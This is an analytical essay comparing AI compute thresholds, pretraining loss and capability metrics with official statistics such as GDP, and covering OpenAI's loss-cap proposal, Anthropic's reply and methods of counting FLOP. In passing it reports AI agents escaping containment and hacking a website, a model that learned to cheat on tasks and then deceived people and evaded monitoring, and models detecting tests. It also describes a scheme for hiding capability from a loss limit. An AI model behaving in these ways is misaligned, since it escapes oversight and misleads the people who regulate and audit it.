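# How compute thresholds and AI capability metrics become contested official statistics

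## What compute thresholds, capability metrics and official statistics are

A compute threshold is the amount of computation above which a law, or a company's own commitment, begins to apply to an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The two most important thresholds at present are in the European Union's AI Act and California's frontier AI law, SB 53. Extra duties begin at 10^25 arithmetic operations of training under the AI Act and at 10^26, ten times as many, under SB 53. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, estimated around the middle of 2025 that 33 publicly disclosed models were at or above 10^25. It gave estimates above 10^26 for only two of them, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (an admittedly speculative 1.5 × 10^26). OpenAI's GPT-4, at about 2.1 × 10^25, is above the European threshold and well below the Californian one. *Trends in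 Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028.

A capability metric is a number, such as a test score, meant to express what a model can do rather than what went into making it. Governments and AI companies now use both compute thresholds and capability metrics to make decisions, and the people affected argue over how to define and calculate them. Statisticians have had similar arguments over economic growth and inflation for most of a century, and have built institutions to contain them. Compute thresholds and capability metrics are now used much like official statistics, but with very little of that institutional protection.

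### From a training run to a number

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, used to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers set the parameters through a training run, in which a program starts from random values and adjusts them a little at a time, on thousands of chips for weeks or months.

In pretraining, the first stage, a model predicts the next piece of an enormous body of text, and the training program corrects the model's parameters after each miss. Developers track progress with the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text they have held back, so lower is better. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks, and the program strengthens whatever led to a good result. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, lists solving science problems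 and writing code among the skills models learn at this later stage, and points out that pretraining loss does not depend on it at all. Jared Kaplan is the chief science officer of Anthropic. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability tests.

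Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP measures the total amount of computation, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. People often confuse the two because the abbreviations look alike. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares the amount to the distance a car has travelled. A chip that runs at 10^15 operations per second for 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, performs 10^22 operations. In that time, a thousand such chips would reach the European threshold and ten thousand would reach the Californian one. A smaller cluster would take longer to reach the same totals. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, recommended that EU lawmakers write "FLOP" instead of "FLOPs" to avoid confusing amount with speed.

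To measure a model's capability, an evaluator gives it a set of questions or tasks and reports the share it gets right, combines several tests into an index, or estimates a time horizon. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A model with a 50% time horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person four hours.

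Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces for final use in a given period. Statisticians count only final goods so that they don't count flour twice, once when the mill sells it and again as part of the bread. They also leave out most unpaid work at home, so hiring a nanny adds to GDP but looking after your own child does not. A consumer price index tracks what households pay. Statisticians collect prices and weight each item by its share of household spending. If rent takes 40% of spending and rises by 10% while every other price stays flat, the index rises by 4%. With the same prices but a weight of 30% for rent, it rises by 3%. Many governments raise pensions in line with such an index, so that one-point difference changes what pensioners receive and what the government spends.

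### What makes a statistic official

Official statistics are usually judged against the UN General Assembly's *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* (2014). According to the UN Statistics Division's *The Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics*, the Conference of European Statisticians first adopted the ten principles in 1991. The UN Statistical Commission followed in 1994. The principles require a public agency that works under published laws, chooses its methods on "strictly professional considerations", explains its sources and methods, and makes its results available impartially. The agency may comment when somebody misuses its figures, and it must keep each respondent's data confidential and use them only for statistics. The preamble adds that legal and institutional frameworks must guarantee all this at every political level. The resolution does not bind governments,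 and some have ignored it.

AI figures have a weak legal mandate. California has perhaps gone furthest. Every year, starting no later than 1 January 2027, the California Department of Technology must assess whether the state's definition of a frontier model still fits and recommend changes. This duty covers only the definition, and developers still do the counting. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the design behind the law, under which companies, holding much of the expertise, devise their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies have powers to verify their claims. The best-known public tally of models above each threshold comes from Epoch AI, which has no legal duty to produce it and could stop at any time.

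Epoch AI documents its methods better than the developers do, though the developers hold the data. Where they release too little to calculate training compute directly, Epoch infers it from test scores. On models whose compute it knew, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It also lists 22 further models that it believes fall under 10^25 operations but cannot confidently rule out. Each company could make most of this estimation unnecessary by publishing one line with its operation count. Heim notes that companies used to publish these counts and now seldom do, probably for competitive reasons. Even when OpenAI and Anthropic both published their pretraining loss in late 2026, they had measured it on different datasets, so their curves can't be compared.

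Capability metrics also raise a question of independence. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help competitors. METR could state its main conclusions freely and disclose that redactions had happened, which is more than many auditors can do. Secrecy alone would not fail the UN test, since statistical offices routinely keep company data secret. But those offices decide for themselves how much they can publish from confidential returns, whereas in METR's case the company under assessment decided. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*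 goes further towards self-reporting. The company chose three measures of itself (how much of its AI research AI performs, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute), published its own figures for them, and said that it planned to bring in outside evaluators from several organisations to monitor them. This reporting may be honest, but it is voluntary.

Compute reporting fits poorly with the confidentiality principle of official statistics. Where officials respect that principle, a bakery that fills in a statistical survey knows the tax inspector will never see its answers, so it has little reason to distort them. A developer has more reason to distort its training compute figure, because that number decides whether the law applies to it.

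### Where an interest can enter

An interested party is anyone who gains or loses money, freedom or standing depending on a figure's value. Such a party can influence the figure through the concept being measured, the counting rule or the reported data.

The concept is what a number is supposed to measure. One Epoch AI page defines frontier models as those in the top 5 by training compute when they were released, while Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* uses the top 10. A model that ranked seventh at release is therefore a frontier model under only one of these definitions. Nothing suggests that anyone's interests explain the difference, and it hardly matters for a chart of trends, but in a statute it would decide who has obligations. Concepts of this kind can also determine whether anyone has to report anything. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI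 hacks*, writes that after OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, the state said the episode did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

Once people agree on a concept, a counting rule determines what goes into the total. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* finds no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most estimates include only the final pretraining run, but the EU's approach also counts later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training text written by another model. Capability metrics also have counting rules. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that an agent's score depends on how much compute the evaluator lets it use. Raising this limit changed both the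 measured capability and the apparent speed of progress.

The reported data are whatever the firm, household or ministry writes on the form. Everything the statistician does afterwards inherits their errors.

Suppose a developer uses 0.9 × 10^25 operations for pretraining, 0.2 × 10^25 for synthetic data and 0.1 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold of 10^25. The developer could lobby for a rule that counts only pretraining. It could lawfully change its training, for example by cutting pretraining short until the total falls below the threshold. Or it could train as planned and report a total of 0.9 × 10^25. Only the last is falsification, so it is a mistake to call all three "gaming". Changing the training may even be what the lawmaker wanted, if a shorter run yields a weaker model.

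The lobbyist sometimes has a good argument, even if it also suits the developer. If this developer uses the same synthetic data to train five models, counting all the compute used to generate the data toward each model counts the same operations five times. National accountants avoid this kind of double counting by not adding flour to GDP separately from the bread made with it. A regulator could answer that the purpose is to gauge how capable each model is, not to add up a national total, and that each of the five got the full benefit of the data. That answer seems right to the extent that compute is used as a proxy for capability.

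### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

People discussing pressure on numbers often cite two general statements, usually in simplified form. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, made the first in a 1975 paper on British monetary management. The Bank had tried to steer policy by a statistical relation between the demand for money, incomes and interest rates, but the relation broke down. Goodhart concluded that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on audits of British universities. Goodhart's original is about a relation between quantities, which can fail without anyone cheating because people change their behaviour in response to the policy.

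In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a paper on evaluating social programmes, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. One example was a schooling experiment in Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas, where contractors were paid according to pupils' gains on achievement tests. The contractors taught pupils the answers to particular test items, which made the scores unreliable as evidence and some of the teaching worse.

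For AI, Campbell's law applies most directly to capability tests, which developers can train towards. Heim expects compute to hold up better, because a developer who cuts compute will generally get a less capable model, but can shift a benchmark score without changing much else. Since 2024, however, the link between compute and capability has been loosening. Radar Digital, citing Kaplan's post, reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, and that some of them set new performance records. Kaplan credits better training methods, which developers want whether or not a threshold exists because compute is expensive, so this trend is not an example of Goodhart's law. Goodhart's law would apply if developers responded to a limit on pretraining alone by relying more on reinforcement learning, as Kaplan warns they might.

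### Numbers as political products

Historians and political scientists have also asked why public life depends on numbers. Theodore Porter argues in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that strict quantification is mostly a response to distrust. Experts prefer to use their judgement when their authority is secure, and they adopt rigid numerical rules when outsiders can challenge them. His best-known case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which made its cost-benefit analysis of dams and waterways increasingly uniform as railways, electric utilities and rival agencies attacked its projects. By this account, a regulator would struggle to defend a bare opinion that a model is dangerous, and would want a measure such as a count of operations.

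Alain Desrosières, a statistician at the French national statistical institute and a historian, argued in *The Politics of Large Numbers* (published in French in 1993) that people must agree to treat unlike cases as equivalent before anyone can count them. That agreement is a convention. Unemployment, for example, had to become a category distinct from poverty or idleness before a government could measure its rate. Once surveys, ministries and benefit offices all use the category, it becomes stable, and people act on it as they would on a solid object. Desrosières therefore regarded official figures as both real and constructed, and thought it unproductive to insist that they are only one or the other.

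Daniel Mügge and Lukas Linsi are political economists who study where present-day economic indicators come from and who benefits from them. In *Economic Statistics as Political Artefacts* (2022), Mügge treats the definitions behind headline figures as choices that create winners and losers, even when they look technical. For their joint article *Globalization and the Growing Defects of International Economic Statistics* (2019), they interviewed senior statisticians and tested the quality of the International Monetary Fund's balance of payments data, which record trade and capital flows between countries. They found that the data were much less accurate than users suppose, and that the concepts fit the economy less well as companies spread production across borders. This can happen without anyone manipulating the figures, because the economy changes while the definitions stay the same. The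 10^26 compute threshold faces a similar problem as AI development changes.

A measure can be informative even if people negotiated its definition. Somebody chose where to put zero on the Celsius scale, and a thermometer still detects a fever. Diane Coyle, in *GDP: A Brief but Affectionate History* (2014), says that GDP is not a natural object, but defends it as a useful, if ageing, guide to growth. The test of a convention is whether it agrees with things that people measure separately. GDP tends to fall when employment and tax receipts fall, though different offices collect those records. Training compute passes a rough version of the same test, because Epoch AI could estimate it from test scores alone to within a factor of 2.2 on average, which would not be possible if compute and capability were unrelated.

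An estimate that may be off by a factor of 2.2 is good enough to tell a 10^24 model from a 10^26 one, but not to place a model that is close to a threshold. Epoch AI inferred from test scores that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro used about 1.6 × 10^25. If that is too high by a factor of 2.2, the true figure is near 7 × 10^24, which is below the European threshold. Heim and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* both recommend using a threshold only as a trigger for closer scrutiny, and estimates this imprecise can't support much more than that.

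## Choosing the quantity to measure

Whether a 2.2-fold error matters depends on what people want the number for, and so does the choice of what to count. The best-documented dispute over that choice took place in Washington in the 1930s and 1940s, over the figure that became GDP. The two sides mostly agreed on the data but disagreed about the figure's purpose.

### Kuznets against the Commerce Department

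In 1932, during the Depression, the US Senate asked the Commerce Department to estimate national income, and the department borrowed the economist Simon Kuznets from the private National Bureau of Economic Research. His report, *National Income, 1929–32* (1934), showed that national income had fallen by about half in three years. Kuznets warned the senators that a nation's welfare can "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income", because the total took no account of how people shared the income or how hard and unpleasant their work was.

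Simon Kuznets wanted national income to come as close to measuring welfare as it could. In 1937 he wrote that a better total would subtract spending on arms, most advertising, much of finance, and the costs that city life imposes on people, such as subways. He also applied to government the rule against counting both flour and the bread made from it. Police, courts and armies protect the conditions in which people produce things, so adding their cost to the value of those things counts it twice. On this view, government belongs in the total only where it gives households something they use, such as schooling, or adds to the country's stock of buildings and equipment.

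During the Second World War, Milton Gilbert, who ran the Commerce Department's national income work, counted everything the government bought as final output and compared war spending with gross national product at market prices, a close relative of today's GDP. He made the case in *War Expenditures and National Production* (1942). People had been dividing the war budget by national income, which adds up wages, profits, rents and interest but leaves out depreciation and business taxes. The price of a tank includes both. Suppose incomes come to 100, depreciation and business taxes to 20, and war spending to 60. Measured against income, the war seems to leave 40 for other uses. But the economy has produced 120 at market prices, so the war leaves 60.

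Wartime agencies needed a measure of total output, including arms. The War Production Board had to know how many tanks and ships the economy could deliver, and the officials who controlled prices had to know how much money households would have to spend and how few goods they could buy with it. A measure of welfare would have provided neither figure. It would also have made the economy appear to shrink during rearmament, which, as Coyle's history of GDP points out, no wartime president wanted to see. Kuznets joined the War Production Board and used national product figures to argue that the military's targets were too high. He accepted that a country fighting for survival could treat arms as an end in themselves, but he wanted them out of the total again in peacetime.

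The choice greatly affected measured wartime growth. By the Bureau of Economic Analysis's current figures, US GDP rose 118% between 1940 and 1944, from about $103 billion to about $225 billion. Government purchases rose from about $16 billion to about $109 billion. Subtracting them leaves growth of only a third, from $87 billion to $116 billion, while consumer prices rose by about a quarter. This subtraction is cruder than Kuznets's method, since he would not have removed every government purchase, but nearly all of the increase in those purchases was military.

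When the war ended, the US government cut its military purchases, and GDP after inflation fell by 11.6% in 1946, one of the steepest one-year falls on record. But unemployment was about 4%, and households were buying far more than the year before. In *Wartime Prosperity?* (1992), Robert Higgs used Kuznets's alternative estimates to argue that consumers saw no wartime boom and that real prosperity returned only in 1946.

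Gilbert's argument suited a department of the government that was buying the arms. It was also right for planning a war, though whether it was right in peacetime is harder to judge. In 1947 the department published a full set of national accounts that still counted all government purchases. Kuznets objected in print the next year, and Gilbert and three colleagues replied that the accounts measured production and its uses, not welfare. Kuznets had a good point about double counting. But his method would have required officials to decide which police patrols and which army divisions served consumers, and it is hard to imagine a government statistician defending that list before Congress every year. The department's rule required no such list, and it is still at the core of GDP.

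### Housework

Neither side counted unpaid housework, which Kuznets later valued at about $23 billion for 1929, more than a quarter of national income. The economist Margaret Reid had offered a workable rule in *Economics of Household Production* (1934), which was to count an activity if the household could have paid somebody else to do it.

National accounts leave out unpaid housework, usually on the grounds that it has no market price. That can't be the whole reason, since national accountants estimate the rent that homeowners would pay themselves. A better argument, also given in the international guidelines for national accounts, is that if cooking dinner is production, everybody who cooks has a job and the unemployment rate means little. Governments fighting a depression needed a figure that moved with paid work. The women who did most of the unpaid work would have benefited from a different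 figure, but no ministry was asking for one on their behalf.

Benjamin Bridgman and colleagues at the Bureau of Economic Analysis estimated in 2012 that counting household production would have raised US GDP by 39% in 1965 but by only 26% in 2010. The gap narrowed because women moved into paid jobs and families started paying for work they used to do themselves. Official GDP counts that work as new output, so it overstates growth over those 45 years by roughly 0.2 percentage points a year.

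### The candidates for AI

For AI, too, there are several quantities to choose from, and each suits a different purpose. The last column of this table lists who would fare best if a regulator imposed duties or limits above some level of the quantity.

| Quantity | When the developer knows it | Who can see it | What it misses | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, from the planned chips and time | The developer, and partly its cloud provider | Better methods and better data | Developers with efficient methods |
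| Pretraining loss | During pretraining, with a good forecast beforehand | The developer alone, unless it publishes the model's parameters | Everything the model learns after pretraining | Developers who are strong in reinforcement learning |
| Test performance | After training | Anyone with access to the model | Skills outside the tests, or skills the model conceals | Developers whose strengths lie outside the tests |
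| Revenue | After the financial year | Accountants and tax offices, often the public | The model itself | Rich start-ups with few sales, and state laboratories |
| Research spending | When the company sets its budget | Accountants, if the company separates out AI | Strong models that cost little | Developers who copy cheaply |

A great practical advantage of compute is that developers can calculate it before training begins. But better methods produce stronger models with the same number of operations. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a Don't Worry About the Vase blog post that collects reactions to OpenAI's proposal, includes a comment by a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus. Speaking personally, Tenobrus prefers loss to compute because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

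Developers can forecast loss as well. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes predicting GPT-4's final loss by fitting a curve to the losses of smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. A loss limit could therefore apply before the expensive part of a run. Outsiders have more trouble calculating loss because they need the exact probability that the raw model gave to each piece of text, which companies that sell access to a finished model rarely expose.

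Test scores come closest to measuring what regulators worry about, but they become available when the developer has already paid for the model and wants to sell it. They also lack a natural unit. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, points out that somebody who scores 6 out of 10 on a maths test is not 50% better at maths than somebody who scores 4.

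Money is the easiest quantity to audit because accountants already check it. SB 53 already reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) for regulating companies by their spending on AI research instead of models by their compute. Financial measures work well for deciding which companies should have a safety department, but they can't show when a particular model has become dangerous.

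### OpenAI's proposal

Pretraining loss became a serious candidate on 22 November 2026, when OpenAI published its own figures and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for loss as a shared measure. Pachocki (2026) writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that modern AI methods mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a program to compress a huge body of data. Compressing text and predicting it are the same problem, because a program that predicts the next word well only has to store the words it fails to predict.

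Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Do this for every token in the test text, a token being the word or piece of a word that a model handles as one unit. Then take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average:

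loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Perplexity is e raised to this loss, and log-perplexity is the loss itself. At a loss of 0.70 the perplexity is about 2, so on average the model is as uncertain about each token as someone guessing a coin toss. At a loss of 0.90 the perplexity is about 2.5.

The proposal is fairly loose. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Pachocki as expecting "further transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he admits he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects current methods of checking a model's behaviour to get worse, and models to get better at noticing when they are being tested. He therefore wants developers to agree on limits, using perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they reach a concrete milestone in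 understanding and monitoring AI. He says such measurements would work however much of the development process AI has taken over, which is an advantage over counting researchers, for example. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

Pachocki concedes that publishing gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties with the measure that Pachocki names: laboratories' figures are hard to compare, loss has little connection to tests that anyone can act on, it ignores progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low loss can go. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the post the company's most important publication in a while.

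METR analysed the data two days later. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. They left OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of the fit. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.902, the loss of OpenAI's o3 model, to 0.70 would take about nine years at the earlier rate and under sixteen months at the later one.

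It is less clear how far to trust the bend in the curve. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits its sample of held-out text is small. Newer models also train on more code, which would help them on a test made of code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov, who did the work at the research group Aether, calculated the perplexity of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture. The results for the three agreed closely. That doesn't settle the matter for OpenAI's private models, but it makes the choice of code look less important.

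### The tokenizer problem

The formula averages over tokens, and each company splits text into tokens with its own program, called a tokenizer. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* reports that GPT-3 chose among about 50,000 distinct tokens and GPT-4 among about 100,000. A tokenizer that splits text into smaller pieces uses more tokens for the same text, and each token is easier to predict. For example, a model that has seen "choco" can easily predict "late".

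Take two invented models reading the same 1,000 words:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1,300 | 1,700 |
| Loss per token | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Total loss for the text | 910 | 1,020 |
| Loss per word | 0.91 | 1.02 |

A predicts the text better than B, but B looks better per token. A limit of 0.65 per token would therefore stop B and let A continue.

A developer could also change its model's loss per token without making the model better or worse. Suppose A's developer switches to a tokenizer that cuts the same words into 1,430 tokens while the total loss stays at 910. The loss per token falls to 0.64, a drop equal to nearly three years of progress at OpenAI's earlier rate. Under a limit, which penalises low loss, the developer would want a higher figure. A tokenizer that cuts the words into larger pieces, giving only 1,170 tokens, would raise it to 0.78 with the same total.

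Davidmanheim says that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any fixed limit. Three OpenAI employees quickly answered that they had made no specific proposal and that adjusting for tokenizers was easy. The adjustment is easy, since dividing by words, characters or bytes instead of tokens removes the problem, and Ivanov did something similar for models with different tokenizers. Davidmanheim's complaint was more about conduct than the calculation. He thought a company acting in good faith shouldn't leave its rival to explain why the rule needs fixing. A similar adjustment matters within OpenAI's own series, because Don't Worry About the Vase notes that the company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and that the published curve may not correct for it.

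### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan answered on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He thanked OpenAI for sharing data that laboratories usually keep secret and called loss an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the curve goes back to the first Claude in 2023 and ends with three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss and a clearly higher capability score than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model.

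Kaplan, though, considers loss a poor basis for a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, gives the three objections: loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, developers can change it by altering the training mix or evaluation format, and a limit on it would push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

There is strong evidence that loss misses capability gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have losses between 0.902 and 0.904, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index of capability tests. GPT-4.5 has a loss of 0.876 and scores only 137. A limit on models with loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Loss understated AI progress when that progress moved from pretraining to reinforcement learning, the reverse of how GDP overstated growth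 when housework moved from the home to the market. Don't Worry About the Vase also observes, from OpenAI's curve alone, that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable.

Anthropic's index is its own, so an outside estimate is useful. Ivanov took 19 open-weight reasoning models released from January 2025 to July 2026 and fitted their scores on Epoch AI's capability index to the loss of the underlying base model and the release date. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models were improving (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the result carries over to the leading companies, which Ivanov thinks is far from given, a cap on loss could at most halve the pace of progress. The effect might be smaller, because companies under a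 cap would presumably spend more on other ways to improve their models.

Loss can also mislead within pretraining. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that loss does not always select the more accurate model, because it penalises confident mistakes so heavily. On a test of ten two-way choices, one model might give the right answer a probability of 0.99 on nine questions and 0.001 on the tenth, for an average loss of 0.70. Another might give the right answer 0.7 on eight questions and 0.4 on the other two. Its average loss is lower, at 0.47, but it gets one fewer question right. On large bodies of ordinary text, loss and accuracy usually improve together, and Raschka is fascinated by how well loss still tracks perceived performance.

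There is less evidence for Kaplan's worry that a cap would push companies towards reinforcement learning. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, by the Chinese commentator 极客慢生活 (2026), explains the reasoning. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, including cheating, and Anthropic research from November 2025 found that a model which learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring in other situations. The mechanism is real, but companies are already putting a lot of effort into reinforcement learning without a cap, and nobody has measured how much further a cap would push them.

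Kaplan instead proposes tracking overall capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic would share data with OpenAI and others and keep helping outside evaluators who audit the developers. Kaplan says the aim is to avoid AI improving itself without human oversight, and these measures suit that aim better than loss does. They are also harder to turn into a limit, because somebody will have to decide which one counts when they disagree. oaoage notes that Kaplan admits the evidence is preliminary and that there is not yet a solid science of alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend.

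### Gaming, overhang and the missing referee

Larsen, Lifland and Westover work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants AI development to slow down now. They consider a simple version of OpenAI's idea, in which, for at least a few months, companies train no model with a lower loss than today's models. They conclude that this would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing down.

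A developer could game a limit on how low a model's loss may go by building an extremely capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any token containing a Z, so a single Z in the test text would make its loss infinite. An auditor would notice an infinite loss, but a much smaller increase could be enough to evade the limit. If one token in a thousand contains a Z and the model gives each of them a probability of e^−100, the average loss rises by 0.10, enough to lift it from 0.65 to 0.75. To catch this, auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to bring out abilities that its developer had hidden. Even then, honest cases would be hard to classify, because a company might have good reasons to train on another objective that worsens the loss, such as predicting several tokens at once.

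They also worry about overhang, meaning progress that researchers have made but not yet used. Under a cap on loss, companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them. Someone could steal these methods, or the companies could use them all at once when the limit loosened. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, makes the same objection and prefers caps on compute. Larsen and colleagues suggest limiting research on pretraining methods as well. They add that an overhang does net harm only if the harm from the later sprint outweighs the benefit of the time gained by the limit, which seems right.

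They go further than Kaplan on reinforcement learning. They find it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for later training alone to produce an AI that is better than people at AI research, which could then build smarter successors despite the cap. They still see this as a reason to add more limits, not to reject the proposed one.

They are least concerned about comparing laboratories, since a third party could compile a shared dataset for all of them. But they find no such third party in Pachocki's post, which doesn't say who would decide whether a company had crossed the threshold.

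### What each company stands to gain

OpenAI gave up an advantage by showing rivals its curve, but it also got to suggest the unit, which in its raw per-token form would have made Anthropic look closer to the limit. A cap on loss would not restrict reinforcement learning, where o1 and o3 show how much OpenAI could gain. But OpenAI's pretraining has been improving faster than ever and it has a better model waiting, so a cap anywhere near 0.70 would soon apply to OpenAI itself. If it had only wanted an advantage, it could have picked a number less likely to constrain it.

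Anthropic's interests don't fully match its argument either. Its three Sonnet models improved through reinforcement learning at almost constant loss, so a cap on loss alone would have left that route open to Anthropic, and Kaplan argued for closing it. But Anthropic scores models on an index it designed, its November model has a much lower loss, and a limit that requires several measures to agree will take effect later than one that uses a single measure. Anthropic would gain from the delay whatever Kaplan's motives were.

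Kaplan is right that loss alone would be a poor limit. Pachocki had already made most of this point when he listed progress outside pretraining among the difficulties and proposed "perplexity and other measurements". The remaining disagreement is about whether companies should adopt an incomplete limit now and add to it, as Larsen and colleagues want, or first agree on a fuller set of measures. The case for starting with loss is that it is a single number, available during training, that both companies already record. A first limit on loss would be worth having if it came with a per-character unit, a shared test text and an auditor who could inspect the raw models, and if nobody assumed that a model within the limit was safe. Loss is the wrong quantity for deciding whether to release a finished model, because by then tests of the model itself are available.

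## Counting the compute used to train a model

Developers can calculate training compute in advance, but only after someone decides whether to count the compute used for work such as generating synthetic data and running experiments that were later abandoned.

### Two ways to count

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two methods and let developers choose. The architecture method starts from the model's design. Each time a model reads a token during training, it multiplies every parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. The training program then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. That gives:

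training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024 with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This matches Meta's own figure. It is nearly four times the European threshold and well under half the Californian one.

The formula is for dense models, in which every token passes through every parameter. Many newer models send each token through only a small part of the network. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for any one token. Using the 37 billion gives 3.3 × 10^24, below the European threshold, while using all 671 billion would wrongly put the model far above it, at 6 × 10^25.

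The formula also leaves out the compute used to compare each token with the ones before it. Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed in a 2020 paper, which the Commission cites, that this compute is negligible if the model's width (how many numbers it uses to represent a token) is much larger than a twelfth of the number of tokens it reads at once. Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384 and read 8,192 tokens at a time for most of its training, so the formula undercounts by about 4%. The Commission's footnote compares the number of tokens with the number of parameters instead of the width, apparently by mistake, and any large language model would meet that condition.

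The hardware method starts from the chips:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the average share of their peak speed that the chips reach. Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B on Nvidia's H100, which has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second in the usual 16-bit format. At full speed, those hours would come to 1.1 × 10^26 operations, above the Californian threshold. At 50% utilisation, which the Commission assumes in some of its examples, they come to 5.5 × 10^25. The two methods give the same total only if utilisation was about 35%.

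Chips run below their peak speed because they wait for data from one another and stop when something breaks. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Chips also repeat some calculations to avoid storing the results, and the architecture method leaves out those repeats. The two methods can agree closely when a developer has measured utilisation. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), a draft from the Commission unit that enforces these rules, uses both to estimate the compute for a model with 1.1 billion parameters. With a reported utilisation of 56%, the estimates are 1.98 × 10^22 and 2.1 × 10^22.

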